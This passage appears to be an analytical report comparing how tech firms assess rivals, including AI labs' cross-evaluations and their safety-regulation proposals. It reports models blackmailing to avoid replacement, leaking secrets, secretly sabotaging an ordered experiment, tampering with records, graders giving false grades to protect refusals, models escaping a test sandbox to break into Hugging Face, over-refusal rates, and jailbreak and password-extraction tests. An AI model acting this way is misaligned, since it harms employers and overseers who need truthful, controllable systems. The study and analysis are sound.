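| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
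| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |

A table like this is good publicity for Google, but Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the results depended partly on which products his colleagues chose to examine. He also published a less flattering comparison, in which Google took 72 days on average to fix flaws in its Pixel phones, the same as Samsung took for its phones and slightly longer than Apple. His data cannot show how quickly companies fix flaws that other people report, because companies may prioritise flaws with a public deadline.

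The dispute with Apple was about how Google described security flaws. In August 2019 Beer (2019), another member of the team, wrote that hacked websites had been breaking into the iPhones of anyone who visited them, in an effort lasting at least two years. Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) did not deny that the flaws existed, but replied that fewer than a dozen sites were involved, all with content related to the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in China. Apple said the sites had operated for about two months and that it was already working on a fix when Google contacted it.

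The two accounts of the timing may be compatible. Beer based his two-year estimate on the versions of Apple's software that the attackers had learned to break into, whereas Apple counted how long the websites had been active.

Beer's post discussed only iPhones, a more serious weakness that Apple did not mention. Gizmodo's *The iPhone-Hacking Sites Google Found Apparently Went After Android and Windows Users* relayed a report in *Forbes* that the same sites had targeted Microsoft's software and Google's Android. CyberScoop reported that the security firm Volexity had found a similar campaign against Uighurs on Android devices. It is not clear how much of this Google knew when it published, but a Uighur reader who switched from an iPhone to an Android phone because of the post might have been no safer.

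Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) raises the general worry that Google is not neutral, because it gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Project Zero says it gives Google's own teams the same deadlines as everyone else and no early access to its reports on other companies' software. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about early access, but they can check how Project Zero has treated Google in public.

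Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports for 2026 as of 3 November. Six had passed the deadline without a fix, the oldest dating from March. Five of those six concerned Google's Pixel phones or Android. That was 5 of the 14 reports on Google's products, compared with 1 of the 93 on all other makers' products. A team protecting Google would probably not have published that list. The team has also given competitors extra time. Of the ten deadline extensions it had granted by July 2025, four went to Apple, one to Microsoft and four to Samsung, though the Samsung flaws also affected Google's phones.

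The choice of targets is harder to judge. Apple received 44 of the 107 reports, more than three times as many as Google. That could reflect how much important software Apple makes, a few researchers' interest in how its devices process images, or a preference for finding fault with a competitor. Giving every company the same deadline does not prevent bias in which products the team examines.

Google is now making the policy stricter. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would abolish the grace period immediately and cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. She argues that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out how to exploit a flaw almost as soon as they see the fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and software flaws, found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, at least for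 flaws recorded up to mid-July. It also found no noticeable change in how long makers took to fix flaws.

The shorter deadlines will be hard to meet. Makers had dealt with 57 of the reports on the 2026 list, but only 19 of those within 30 days. Some companies warned Google that they might fix the flaws it reported ahead of more dangerous ones, or give up on meeting the deadline. If Google keeps fixing flaws in its phones as slowly as it did in 2026, it will be among the companies that the new policy embarrasses most.

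### Useful exposure and misleading attack

These cases differ mostly in what the publisher compared, and less in whether the findings were accurate. AC is more lethal than DC at equal voltage, the cigarette companies' machines did measure less tar, and the attackers had broken into iPhones. But a buyer choosing between two products needs to know how each performs in ordinary use. Householders could learn little about their own risk from the voltages at which Brown compared the two currents, and drug companies compared their own best dose with a competitor's worse one. Project Zero was most informative when it timed every company's repairs in the same way, including Google's, and least informative when it described an attack on one company's phones alone.

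It also mattered whether the publisher had committed to a method before knowing the result. Google could not quietly extend the deadline when its own Pixel phones missed it, because Google had announced the rule years earlier. The sugar foundation had made no such commitment, so it could drop the experiment on sugar and keep paying for research on cyclamate.

A useful exposure usually let the accused company respond by making its product safer. Apple fixed the iPhone flaws within days, which helped users whatever Google's motives were. Westinghouse could have complied with Brown's voltage limit only by giving up its system's main advantage. Cigarette makers could respond by lowering tar, but once machine measurements became the standard, they could meet it without making smoking any safer.

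Knowing who paid for the research was of limited help. New Yorkers would have seen Harold Brown differently had they known about his connection to Edison, which he hid. But many reports of the antipsychotic trials named their sponsors, and a doctor who knew that Lilly had paid for one trial and Janssen for the other still could not tell which drug to prescribe until someone compared the doses.

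## What happens when AI developers test each other's models?

The makers of antipsychotic drugs tested competing products on terms that favored their own. AI developers can do the same, because anyone with an account can query a rival's model. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic has also tested competitors' models without such an agreement.

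### The exchange of summer 2025

The companies tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers had more protection than the results suggest.

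OpenAI (2025) tested whether models keep following a business's instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick each model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. When users pressed the models over several messages to break their instructions, the Claude models resisted slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others.

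OpenAI's reasoning models were better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract forbidden answers. OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside testing group, on 13 simulated jobs that tempt a model to misbehave and lie about it. One job is an impossible programming task, which tests whether the model claims to have finished it. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse.

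The companies' models differed most on factual questions answered without a web search. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. OpenAI said the refusals limited Claude's usefulness and deserved "specific attention".

Either company could have advertised these results. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while another refuses 70 and gets 15 of the other 30 right. The first gives 35 more correct answers, and the second makes 35 fewer errors. Both are right half the time when they answer, so the better choice depends on whether a wrong answer harms the user more than a right one helps. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

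Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, covered behaviour in long simulated conversations and invented workplaces. o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures, but it refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. According to heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic called GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect". Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up agreeing with a simulated user's delusions.

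Each company published results in which the other's model beat its own, so neither report reads much like an attack. But OpenAI repeatedly answered its models' weak results by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched that month and which the exercise did not cover. In Hi-Network's *OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each others' models*, Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate described the publications as a clever way to "frame the safety debate on the industry's own terms". If he is right, both companies gain from that framing, so competition between them would not correct it.

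### Which company each test favours

OpenAI warned readers not to treat its results as an exact comparison. For the test in which users press a model to break its instructions, people had searched for messages that worked on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those messages to Claude.

This method makes Claude look better than it is. Suppose any attack has a 10% chance of working on OpenAI's model and the same chance of working on Claude. OpenAI's testers try 1,000 attacks on their own model and keep the 100 that work. If the models' weaknesses are unrelated, only about 10 of those 100 will work on Claude. OpenAI's model appears to fail ten times as often, though the two would do equally well against new attacks. The real distortion was probably smaller, because models share many weaknesses and the testers may have found some of the attacks using models outside the comparison.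 Even so, Claude's narrow lead over o3 is weak evidence that Claude was better at following instructions.

Training can reverse the bias. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes the model's score on this test, so it has good reason to fix the failures. Suppose it trains its model until only 5 of the 100 known attacks still work, but new attacks work almost as often as before. Claude, which has had no such training, still fails on 10 of the 100. The same test now makes OpenAI's model look twice as safe as Claude. A reader therefore needs to know whether the developer last trained its model before or after collecting the attacks.

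A competitor's private tests avoid this second problem, because a company can hardly train against questions it has never seen. That makes o3's good results in Anthropic's tests more impressive than equally good results on OpenAI's own. OpenAI and Apollo had developed almost all of the 13 simulated jobs by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did about equally well on them. OpenAI's models might have done better than Anthropic's on a neutral set of jobs.

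Another source of bias is the choice of what counts as failure. OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 questions about things its own policies prohibit, each disguised in about 20 ways. One question asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism, and one disguised version asked which tactics had worked "in the past". Both Claude models listed segregation laws, propaganda and similar methods, with a note on why the history matters. OpenAI presented these answers as failures, though a history teacher would probably have accepted them.

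Companies also know how to get better results from their own models than from a competitor's. Anthropic acknowledged that most of its tests used a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice and may have held back OpenAI's reasoning models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic left out a stronger model, o3-pro, because it did not work well with Anthropic's testing software. This is like testing a competitor's drug at the wrong dose, though it may not have been intentional.

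Testing both companies' models identically does not always make the comparison fair. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out. In one test, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. With the extra layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1, which had done poorly without it, scored above 0.75. Leaving the layer out therefore understated how well OpenAI's models could perform in a real product.

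### Blackmail in sixteen models

In June 2025, Anthropic had already published a larger comparison, *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement.

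The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. In some versions, the model also had a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. In another scenario, the model could leak military blueprints to a competitor that shared its goal.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
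|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail. The rankings changed so much between scenarios that none of these columns was a general measure of safety. A critic could have used the leak results to embarrass OpenAI or the blackmail results to embarrass Anthropic.

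Anthropic's own model tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the highest rate in the main blackmail test. A company that only wanted to attack its competitors would be unlikely to publish that result. The comparison may still have helped Anthropic. Its Claude 4 system card had already attracted wide attention by reporting the blackmail, and customers now learned that switching to another leading developer would not necessarily avoid the problem.

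One of Anthropic's alignment researchers told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This aim fits a company seeking rules for the whole industry better than one trying to take a rival's customers. It also explains the choice of such a dramatic scenario, which makes the rates a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic said it knew of no real case.

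The method was biased against Claude. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and they did not search for scenarios in which other models would do worse. Small changes to a prompt could greatly affect the results. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the original prompt, but did so 12% of the time after the researchers made a short addition to it.

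### The tests of 2026

Anthropic also released its code so outsiders could repeat the experiment. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under every condition, even when told no human would review their actions.

Some of that improvement may be specific to the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped blackmailing in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. That is still far below the 96% for Opus 4, so recognising tests probably explains only a small part of the change.

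Lynch and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models from six developers in new scenarios. In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment that its employer has ordered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The ten other models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes did so openly.

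In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude Opus 4.7 did worst in a scenario about leaking an employer's secrets, leaking them in 3 of 20 runs.

Twenty runs are too few to rank models by small differences. A model that leaks 3 times in 20 could have a true rate between about 5% and 36%, and one that never leaks could have a true rate as high as 16%. Gemini's 11 acts of sabotage are too many to attribute to chance, but the researchers had developed that scenario partly by trying it on Gemini. They had also tried it on Claude Opus 4.5, which never sabotaged the experiment secretly, so the way they developed the scenario does not easily explain the gap on its own.

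Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results as a general ranking, and propose that developers and evaluators share fixed scenarios that favour no company's models. They also needed a standard for good behaviour. Google has not published a description of Gemini's intended behaviour comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's for their models, so they judged the sabotage partly by Anthropic's description. Hiding sabotage from an employer would fail almost any standard, but in closer cases the result could depend on which standard is used.

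### When a developer's model grades the answers

Developers often use AI models as graders because people cannot read thousands of transcripts. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude than about OpenAI's models. It tended to fail answers that politely redirected a request instead of refusing it. When a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell unwanted tenants, Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants by applying the same lawful criteria to everyone, and the grader failed it. After checking many results by hand, OpenAI concluded that such errors explained most of its reasoning models' lead over Claude in that test.

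Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score its side of the exchange, and models can favour their own answers, a problem known as self-preference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared models' verdicts with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the human judges did, and an early Claude model about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to determine whether models are biased towards their own answers. The models were also judging general answer quality, so the figures may not apply to safety tests.

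The bias may depend more on how familiar the writing is than on who made the model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that training a model to recognise its own writing better also made it favour that writing more.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to classify the blackmail transcripts, and Claude Opus 4 still tied for the worst result. Self-preference cannot explain this, because a grader that favoured Claude would have understated Opus 4's blackmail rate. The same bias would matter much more if Anthropic announced that Claude had beaten a competitor by three percentage points.

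A second grader from another company can reveal some of these problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to check Claude's grades on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI built. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't address the request. The disagreement was about what even-handedness required, and does not look like bias toward either company.

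Lynch and colleagues found a larger bias in Claude graders. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, for ethical reasons, to follow an instruction such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told the grader that this answer would be used to train future models not to refuse.

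Five Claude graders gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for graders from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The Claude graders were protecting behaviour they approved of, whether or not it was their own. The researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models treat as important, so other companies' graders might show similar bias on other subjects.

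A clearer definition of obedience cut the Claude graders' errors to between 7% and 23%, partly because several then refused to give a grade. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade their main scenarios. This reduces the risk of bias towards Claude, but they were also testing GPT-5.5.

### Claims about DeepSeek

In February 2025 Amodei told the podcast *ChinaTalk* that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would produce information about biological weapons. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against doing so. He also said that he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, but that they might soon be. Anthropic did not publish the questions, the answers or the scores, and Amodei did not say which model it had tested.

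Amodei had a competitive and a political interest in the comparison. DeepSeek's R1 model had just alarmed American investors by performing well at a low price, and days earlier he had published an essay calling for tight limits on advanced chip exports to China. But he conceded that the models were not yet dangerous, which weakened his case and is some evidence that he was reporting what Anthropic had found.

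Other testers soon confirmed that R1 was easy to misuse. Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported that all 50 of their harmful prompts worked on it. The same attack worked 96% of the time on a Llama model and 86% on GPT-4o, so the weakness was not limited to Chinese models.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

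CAISI's results support Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards, but do not show that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. A model may answer every question and still give only textbook information. To measure the danger, a tester would have to compare how far people get with and without the model.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, though it does not itself compete with DeepSeek. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's report as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so researchers anywhere can check CAISI's results by repeating the tests on the same model, and DeepSeek cannot stop competitors from doing the same.

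Later tests suggest that the gap depends on the behaviour and the year. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as GPT-4.1 and better than Claude Opus 4. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had largely removed this kind of misbehaviour from their newest models, but *From 8B to Frontier* still reported a 100% murder rate for DeepSeek V3.2 in its simulation.

### Access after the 2025 exchange

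Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude about four weeks before the joint results came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* relays a *WIRED* report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models, according to the *WIRED* statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

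Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is hard to apply because the same test can serve both safety research and product development. OpenAI's comparisons had reportedly included prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse. Claude's answers could reveal a fault in the model and also help OpenAI improve its own product.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told TechCrunch that they hoped to extend the testing to more subjects and future models (*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). The companies do not appear to have published a second round of tests.

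In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement to test each other's models. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It would have covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have examined the other's most advanced internal models.

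Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies' testing plan collapsed after reaching the contract stage, and blames a structural weakness in all voluntary safety agreements. Each company would have gained from finding faults in the other's models and lost from having faults found in its own, so either might have backed out once it expected to do worse. OpenAI still said that month that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

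Without an agreement, a competitor may not know which model it is testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards may protect the public, but a tester who mistakes one model's answers for the other's will publish the wrong result. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI avoided much of this problem by relaxing their safeguards for each other.

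## Whom would the safety rules proposed by AI developers burden?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could not agree on testing each other's models, but both asked governments to require some form of independent checks. Critics accuse them of wanting rules that would shut out smaller and more open competitors. The companies reply that they would bear most of the burden themselves. The wording of the proposals can settle part of this argument, because it determines which companies would have to comply and what they would have to do.

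### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were harming startups. Trump's staff soon put much the same phrase into a draft executive order. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the draft also called California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, "complex and burdensome". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November over an Anthropic report on a cyberattack.

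David Sacks makes a later version of the charge in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He thinks Anthropic wants regulation so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, which would eliminate startups and open models. He compares the agency he fears to the DMV, the American office that licenses drivers, and expects developers to wait for approval of their models while China imposes no such delay.

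In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale extended the criticism to OpenAI. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic, so he would probably profit from an oligopoly that included it. That makes him a more credible critic than a direct competitor, though he has also invested in other technology companies that might prefer looser rules.

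Amodei answered in August that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though large chains probably find it easier to comply. But kitchen inspections are cheap and restaurants are numerous, so the restaurants' survival is weak evidence of what an expensive rule would do in an industry with only a handful of leading companies.

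### Open-weight models and compulsory tests

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its closed models.

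The companies that signed had commercial interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort, sells chips to people who run open models on their own machines.

Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published at the end of July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He asked instead for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

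American officials were already considering a ban that would have helped Anthropic, and Amodei gave them reasons not to adopt it. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But he did so only after critics had accused him of wanting a ban, so he also had a reputation to protect.

OpenAI's position was less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed developers stood to gain from closer scrutiny of them. But OpenAI has an open model of its own, and a spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness". According to Amodei, the industry letter called for targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation, so OpenAI could sign it and keep campaigning on the issue.

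The compulsory tests that Amodei proposed would cost developers money, but an open-weight developer might find passing them harder than paying for them. Suppose Northgate and Calder have equally capable models, each of which would help an attacker in 30 of 100 attempts without safeguards. Northgate keeps its model closed and uses filters and account monitoring to stop 29 of those 30, leaving one success in 100. Calder publishes its weights, so an attacker can run the model without those safeguards and still succeed 30 times. If the law allows no more than 5 successes in 100, Northgate passes and Calder fails.

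Calder would fail the test because its model is more dangerous, much as the ozone treaty burdened companies because their gases did damage. Comparing Calder with Northgate is fair only if Northgate's safeguards work as well in practice as in the test. The comparison also leaves out benefits that only Calder's model provides. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models more freely. A rule that made such models unavailable would make it harder for outsiders to do safety research.

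Testing before release would also miss some of the dangers of closed models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) cites an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took about ten days to notice. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the accident, because it happened during a test.

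Mishcon de Reya thinks a rich developer could handle compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team. It calls Amodei's exemption for less capable models the right structure, but does not want AI developers alone to set the threshold. The threshold matters because Kimi K3 showed that a company can approach the frontier for much less money. As costs fall, small developers will cross any fixed threshold. Raising it as the best models improve would spare them, but could also exempt a model that can help make a virus, which is just as dangerous when better models exist.

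American law also cannot make a Chinese developer test a model before publishing its weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and hopes that China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons. Without that cooperation, American open-weight developers would pay for tests that their Chinese competitors could skip. Congress could prevent this by barring American companies from using untested models, but that would come close to the ban Amodei opposes.

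### The Massachusetts bill

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed openly over a bill in Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state Senate voted to require independent evaluations of the largest developers' models. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted states to follow Illinois, which requires only a yearly audit. Google also disagreed with Anthropic about the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

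Axios reported that the evaluations would take place every six months, and The Information reported every four. The amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires an independent evaluation at least once every 120 days, so four months is right. The six-month figure probably comes from a separate requirement that developers update their own risk reports at least every 180 days.

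The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and publish their findings. They would also check whether the developer's own report was complete and its reasoning sound. The developer would have to show them its most capable models, and its risk report would have to cover any internal model materially more capable than the models it sells. The bill would therefore cover the period before release, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

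The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) that the evaluations would apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This would exempt small companies. It would also exempt a developer that gave away a very dangerous model and earned little from it. A revenue threshold protects small companies better than the capability threshold that Amodei wants nationally, but it protects the public less well.

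The developer could pay its evaluator at market rates if the state had found no other funding, but the payment could not depend on the result. The attorney general would have to set standards for evaluators and could publish ratings of their rigor. These provisions would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator.

The bill requires an evaluation soon after each risk report and at least every 120 days, so a developer that updated its report only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year. If each cost $5 million, an invented figure, the total would be $20 million. That is 4% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

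OpenAI's main complaint was that the reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared. Donnie Fowler, who leads its work on state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Evaluations this frequent would certainly take up OpenAI engineers' time. But the clause that requires them does not require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to stop development.

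The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The underlying bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 24 minutes in the third quarter.

Anthropic would find the bill easier to obey than a developer with no similar practices in place. It already publishes risk reports, and METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed its risk assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But a company that only wanted to make its existing practices compulsory could have stopped at a yearly audit. The stronger version would expose Anthropic to frequent public criticism from evaluators with access to its best internal models.

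The bill may never become law. The House passed its version without the AI provisions, and the two chambers have been negotiating since July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the chambers had not agreed by early December and that the bill will lapse unless they pass it by 5 January.

### The leaked federal draft

Anthropic has generally defended state AI laws when there is no strong federal law. When the US Senate considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, Amodei opposed it and proposed a national disclosure rule instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* notes that Anthropic was already publishing the information the rule would require. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal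 bill in June 2026 that would override some state laws. Days later, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Supporters of AI safety, who usually count Anthropic as an ally, objected that it was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

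Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois and require outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would also impose heavier duties on larger developers, according to Capitol Releases. Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

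Anthropic's proposal would make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The government could act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would not need to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

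Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

Hashim thinks the draft handles company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. But he also thinks business interests shaped it, and that a company the executive branch had targeted was trying to protect itself. This is plausible, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave it good reason to fear that officials would misuse a broad power to block models. The draft's limits on that power would also protect every other developer, though.

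*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would change the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The FRONTIER Act was also revised, and by December it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

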